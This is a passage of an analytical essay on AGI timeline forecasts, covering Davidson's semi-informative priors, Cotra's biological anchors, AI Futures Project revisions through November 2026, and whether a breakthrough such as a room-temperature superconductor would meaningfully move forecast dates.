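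The three-year figure depends most on the assumption that an AI that is ahead in mathematics will also be ahead in the rest of the economy. Lean can show exactly which step of a proof is wrong, and an AI can use it as often as needed. Most jobs have no comparable check. Understanding AI suggests that models might be able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. If mathematical ability had no bearing on other work, fast progress in mathematics would not bring transformative AI any closer, and the forecast should not change.

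It is also unclear how much of the work Claude could have done alone. Alpöge says he steered the project toward a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his knowledge of some of the mathematics. This is strong evidence that AI can do original mathematics at the highest level, but weaker evidence that it can choose a research direction without an expert. No person fully understands the proof yet, so mathematicians can't say how many new ideas it contains. Jonathan Keating of Oxford found many familiar ideas in October's proof of the weaker result, but his first impression was that the new proof is very different.

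A rival proof could make AI's achievement look a little less exceptional. Months earlier, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft, written without AI, with other mathematicians, who are still working through it. If it is correct, a person could solve the problem in the same year, and forecasters have overestimated how much more capable than people an AI had to be to solve it.

The proof may bear more directly on AI research, since some of the work of improving AI models resembles mathematics. But neither the proof nor the two superconductors tested whether an AI can make discoveries that depend on slow, messy experiments. An AI would pass that test if it proposed a new kind of superconductor, correctly predicted its critical temperature and worked out how to make it. If the material also worked at room temperature, forecasters would have to consider both its uses and the evidence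 about AI, and the evidence about AI would probably change their dates more.

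## How forecasters have revised their dates

In 2018, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, put his median date for AGI at about 2070. By the end of 2022, he had moved it to 2027. None of his published reasons for the change is a discovery in physics. Some forecasting methods have no input that such a discovery would change. Others include hardware among several inputs, but errors in the other inputs have usually mattered more.

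### Years of failure as evidence

In his 2021 *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy tried to forecast AGI while ignoring almost everything known about how AI works. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person can, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who had gone into isolation when AI research began in 1956. Each year this person learned only how many researchers and how much computation the field was using, and that nobody had built AGI yet.

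He started from Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of something that has never happened. After n failed attempts, the rule gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. This is far too optimistic for AI. As Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out, researchers applying the rule in 1956 would have had to give AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving within a year and a 91 percent chance within ten years.

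Davidson replaced the 2 with a much larger number, N, so that the chance in the first year is 1/N and the chance after n years of failure is

1/(N + n).

With N = 300, 65 years of failure reduce the yearly chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 365. The chance of success within the next 16 years is then 16/(364 + 16) = 4.2 percent, which agrees with Davidson's central estimate for 2036 when each calendar year counts as one attempt. Another year of failure would reduce the yearly chance to 1 in 366.

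The result depends heavily on N, which Davidson chose by comparing AGI with other ambitious goals. Scientific fields often achieve such goals within decades, so he thought AGI had at least a 5 percent chance of being achieved in the field's first 50 years. But he counted only two technological changes in the last 10,000 years, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, that transformed work and society as much as AGI would. He called these judgments highly subjective.

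Davidson counted attempts in calendar years, but also in 1 percent increases in the total research done and in 1 percent increases in the computation used for the largest AI system so far.

| What counts as one attempt | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Where a hardware discovery enters |
|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 4% (range 1–9%) | Nowhere |
| 1 percent more research | 8% (range 2–15%) | Only if it attracts more AI researchers |
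| 1 percent more computation in the largest system | 15% (range 2–22%) | It adds attempts |

Suppose the largest system's computation were going to grow 10,000-fold by 2036, which takes 926 increases of 1 percent, each counted as an attempt. If a discovery multiplied that computation by another ten, it would add 231 attempts and raise the estimate under this definition from 15 percent to about 18 percent. Davidson gives the three definitions equal weight, according to Epoch AI, so their average would rise by one percentage point. His overall estimate, which also allows for AGI being impossible, was an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1 to 18 percent.

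In one variant of the model, AGI requires completing several independent tasks. Years of failure lower the forecast less in this variant, because nobody would have expected every task to be complete early on. Epoch AI reports that variants like this one don't change the final probabilities much, but they can change how much a discovery raises the forecast. If three equally difficult tasks together have an 8 percent chance of being complete by 2036, each has a 43 percent chance, and completing one today raises the combined chance to 19 percent. With ten tasks, as in the estimate by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, completing one raises it from 8 to 10 percent.

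Davidson presented these figures as a starting point that other evidence could raise or lower, because they leave out how capable AI already is and how fast it is improving. He also concluded that the failure to build AGI by 2020 did not by itself justify a probability below 5 percent of AGI by 2036.

### How the biological anchors went wrong

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's, had taken a more detailed approach in 2020. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she first estimated how much computation the human brain does, and then how much it would take to train an AI that does the same amount. Because nobody knew the right comparison, she used several, which she called biological anchors, and took a weighted average. She then estimated how quickly the computation available for training would grow to meet that requirement.

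Besides spending and algorithms, Cotra's method accounts for hardware by estimating how much computation each dollar would buy. A new material could raise that figure.

A simplified version shows how much that would matter. Suppose that in 2020 transformative AI needed a trillion times more effective compute than the largest training run had used, and that effective compute grows by a factor of g each year. The wait is then

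ln(10¹²)/ln g years.

Cotra's inputs imply growth of about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, the wait is 21.6 years, until 2041. Her full model gave a date in the 2050s because it combined many possible requirements and allowed growth to slow.

| Change to the simplified forecast | Years saved |
|---|---|
| AI needs half as much computation | 0.5 |
| Chips suddenly do ten times as much per dollar | 1.8 |
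| Chips improve by 100 percent a year instead of 49 | 4.0 |
| Effective compute grows 7.2-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold | 7.6 |
| Effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold | 9.9 |

Scott Alexander uses the growth rate in the last row in his February 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* The rate comes from John Crox's 2025 comparison of the forecasts with Epoch AI's data on what had happened since. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation. She did not allow for longer training runs, but her largest mistake was expecting algorithms to improve by about 30 percent a year, when they improved by about 200 percent. On a logarithmic scale, the mistake about algorithms explains about three-quarters of the difference between 3.6 and 10.7.

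A single jump in hardware would have to multiply computation per dollar by more than 300,000 to save as much time as that correction does. An error this large in the growth rate is equivalent to missing a tenfold hardware breakthrough about every two years.

Cotra's figure for algorithms came mostly from one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 program, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68 percent a year. She reduced that figure because she expected faster progress on a narrow test that researchers could aim at directly than on something as broad as transformative AI. Later research suggested the opposite, because researchers had already made most of the easy improvements on simple tasks and had more left to find on hard ones. But even 68 percent would have been far too low. It would have moved the simplified forecast only to 2038,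 while the corrected inputs give 2031.

Cotra had written that she knew less about algorithmic progress than about any other main part of the model. Her method did allow for a breakthrough that would make it possible to train transformative AI. The error was in her estimate of ordinary, steady progress.

In 2023 Davidson published a version in which AI speeds up its own development, and the median moved from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put the corrected growth rates into that version, the median moved to 2030. Alexander finds this encouraging for forecasting, because correcting two inputs would have produced a very good forecast six years in advance.

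*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* is more critical, arguing that averaging several estimates helps only if the method behind them is sound, and that one of Cotra's anchors shows her method wasn't. That anchor counted all the computation done by animal brains during evolution, more than 90 percent of it by nematode worms. Alexander answers that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the date. The table supports him on this point, since even a hundredfold error in the requirement would move the date by less than four years.

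The two also disagree about whether a new idea has upset the forecast. In his criticism of Cotra, Yudkowsky predicted that people would find a different way to build AI before the date her method gave. Alexander thinks that hasn't happened. He counts one recent break in the trend, when companies began letting models do much more computation while answering a question, but doubts that it was big enough to explain the error. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* treats that break as the kind of change Yudkowsky meant. It estimates that GPT-5 used no more than about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter there replied that extra computation during answering soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace growth in training for long.

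### Social pressure on forecasts

A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested a different reason for Cotra's late date, which was that people around her would have found a much earlier one hard to take seriously. The reader thought that if she had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the answer sounded reasonable. The reader didn't accuse her of doing this deliberately.

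In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast earlier, to 2040, as opinion around her shifted the same way. She attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversation rather than to events. Replying to a reader, Alexander said she'd had little room to choose a different figure for algorithms because there was only one study she could use. The reader answered that her 2022 revision listed about five changes, none of which was simply to raise that figure. She could therefore have reached an earlier date in 2020 by other means.

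That shows Cotra could have adjusted the result, but not that she did. The reader also admitted that the theory is very hard to disprove. An honest forecaster who finds a mistake will often move in the same direction as everyone else, because others are finding the same mistake. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* complained more broadly that any bureaucracy can sincerely produce a long report full of equations whose conclusion doesn't shock the bureaucracy itself.

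If social pressure affects forecasts, people may revise theirs after a famous discovery partly because others are doing so. The size of the revisions would then overstate how much people had learned from the discovery. The LK-99 markets similarly rose and fell with media attention.

### GPT-4 and LK-99 in the same year

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before the LK-99 preprints, so forecasts from before and after that year allow a rough comparison of their effects.

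AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives past medians for Kokotajlo and for Eli Lifland, another author of the scenario. Lifland's median was about 2050 in July 2022 and 2038 in January 2024. He doesn't remember exactly why he moved it twelve years earlier, but thinks it was probably because AI had progressed faster than he expected, citing GPT-4, and perhaps also because he had thought more about Cotra's revised forecast. He doesn't mention LK-99.

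Kokotajlo's median was 2027 in both December 2022 and November 2023, so neither GPT-4 nor LK-99 changed the year he gave. He had lowered it from 2029 earlier, around the time he joined OpenAI. However, a median rounded to the nearest year can't show a change of a few weeks, and even the highest market odds on LK-99 would have justified a change of less than three months.

Earlier revisions also followed news about AI. Lifland moved his median from 2060 to 2050 in 2022, after he and other forecasters badly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on a mathematics test and a general knowledge test. These forecasts aren't independent evidence, as his mention of Cotra shows.

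### Later in 2025, sooner in 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later for most of 2025, then earlier again in 2026. The table gives their median dates for AGI, by which they mean AI that can match or beat the best human experts at nearly every intellectual task.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo: the gap between test scores and real work. Lifland: results from the *AI 2027* models |
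| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland: errors in the model, and evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: events were slower than in the scenario. Lifland: early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Little change |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress on programming |

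Some of these reasons were events in the world, and others were mistakes found in a model. In July 2025, Lifland moved his forecast two years later partly because of such mistakes, so a forecaster could have had good reason to change the date that month without learning anything new about AI.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", an AI good enough at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In April, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

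Both relied heavily on METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of the tasks an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 after better measurements and results from new models. He was also impressed enough by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at an 80 percent success rate, from three years to one.

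If ten doublings remained, the faster doubling time alone would bring the date forward by 10 × 1.5 = 15 months. Cutting the requirement to a third would remove 1.6 doublings and save about six more months. As with the biological anchors, the faster rate moves the date more than the lower requirement does.

By August the group had developed a method it preferred, which was to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers and extrapolate that speedup (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Kokotajlo's median guesses were that AI made programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speedup. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in May 2028. If the gain doubled every 3.5 months, as surveys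 of Anthropic employees suggested, the wait would be 15 months.

The current speedup is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4x in April 2026. A METR study found between 1.04x and 1.2x, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo's figure of 2x is a compromise between the two estimates.

Combining this method with others, the group published these forecasts for an automated coder:

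| Forecaster | 10 percent chance by | Median | 90 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians are about two years apart, but Lifland's range ends forty years later than Kokotajlo's. A hardware discovery that takes ten or twenty years to reach data centres has a fair chance of arriving in time to matter under Lifland's forecast, but almost no chance under Kokotajlo's.

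Simple extrapolation of the speedup can't account for a new material. AI Futures Project's full model can, because it includes the growth of computing power. But the group notes that the model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up hardware research. Lifland and Halstead each allow for this by adjusting the model's estimate of how quickly AI improves after it can automate programming, and both expect faster improvement than the model predicts.

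The group also compares events with its scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75 percent. Such comparisons can reveal a mistaken growth rate within a year or two, whereas an error in a forecast that gives only a final date can go unnoticed for much longer.

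### The forecasts of November 2026

The largest recent revision came less than three months after the August forecasts. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help.

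Even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November below 4 percent. Forecasts should change only to the extent that new evidence is surprising, so a result this unexpected warranted a large revision.

The authors all now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this as the point where a company would rather depend entirely on automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave this a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. The authors also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

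These forecasts depend on more than METR's report. An extrapolation of how well AI chooses research directions gave a date between July and September 2027, one based on how many research tasks Anthropic had automated gave late 2027, and self-reported productivity gains gave mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of its full model that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, the median was February 2027. The median was later when the group also required the runs to match a lower estimate for May.

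The methods overlap because several use reports from the same company. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, warned of possible errors, and couldn't determine why their earlier model had been wrong. If overall progress were only 1.3 times as fast, the low end of METR's range, the part due to AI would be about 1.2 times, which would have been much less surprising in August.

A lasting 1.7-fold acceleration would matter far more than most hardware discoveries. Each year would bring 1.7 years of progress at the old rate, a gain of more than eight months. At the 10.7-fold annual growth rate in Alexander's retrospective, a tenfold improvement in chips would bring a one-time gain of a little less than a year.

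Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier in 2026, though some by less. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research raised the probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to just under 30 percent. The main reason was how well AI now handles very large programming tasks whose results are easy to check.

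None of these is a forecast of transformative AI, because the milestones describe AI's capabilities rather than its economic effects. The August and November forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as the technology allows.

### Signs that forecasters watch for

Several forecasters have tried to say in advance what would change their minds. In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025), Steve Newman wrote the slowest and fastest scenarios he could argue for and looked for events that would be likely in one and unlikely in the other. He defined AGI as AI that can replace people at more than 95 percent of economic activity at a competitive cost. In the slow scenario, AI has not radically changed the world by 2035. Even in the fast scenario, he had trouble imagining AGI before the end of 2028 without several pieces of luck.

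He thought the most important question was how much AI was speeding up AI research, but doubted that people outside the leading companies would be able to tell. METR's report has since provided an estimate for one of those companies. For the general public, his list included:

- AI that reasons well about problems without clear right answers, as well as about mathematics and programming
- widespread use of agents that work independently for hours and resist attempts to trick them
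- adoption by people who haven't rearranged their work to suit AI
- a larger model that improves on many abilities at once
- spending on data centres that keeps growing by a steady percentage
- at least one major breakthrough a year in how AI works.

The breakthroughs he had in mind would let an AI keep learning as it works, or use information stored outside the model. The list includes no physics result. He thought fast progress would need at least one breakthrough a year as important as the first reasoning models, so he gave single discoveries a large role, but only discoveries about AI. The further reading for 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* points to measures of AI's abilities, AI companies' finances and the world's AI computing capacity, and it includes no physics result either.

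A room-temperature superconductor would be a poor indicator by Newman's method because it is about equally likely in his fast and slow scenarios. It might still have some causal effect on the date, but forecasters can expect to learn little by watching for it. If an event has probability p, and the forecast date would differ by D depending on whether it happens, the average size of the change when forecasters find out is

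2p(1 − p)D.

If a claim like LK-99's has a 2 percent chance of being confirmed, and the forecasts with and without confirmation differ by six months, learning the result changes the forecast by about a week on average. For a question with even odds and a two-year difference, the average change is one year. The best indicators are therefore events that could easily go either way and would lead to very different forecasts. Even an enormously important event is a poor indicator if it almost certainly won't happen soon.

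Forecasters can also disagree about what an indicator means. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores on AI tests than people who expected it later. But someone who thinks the tests have little to do with most real work can expect high scores and still expect human-level AI to take a long time. A high score would give that person less reason to revise their forecast.

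Spending on data centres is the item on Newman's list closest to a physics result, but it would be hard to interpret. If a new material made computation much cheaper, companies might build more data centres because each was worth more, or spend less because they needed fewer chips. To detect the discovery's effect on AI, a forecaster would do better to watch how much computation companies were using.
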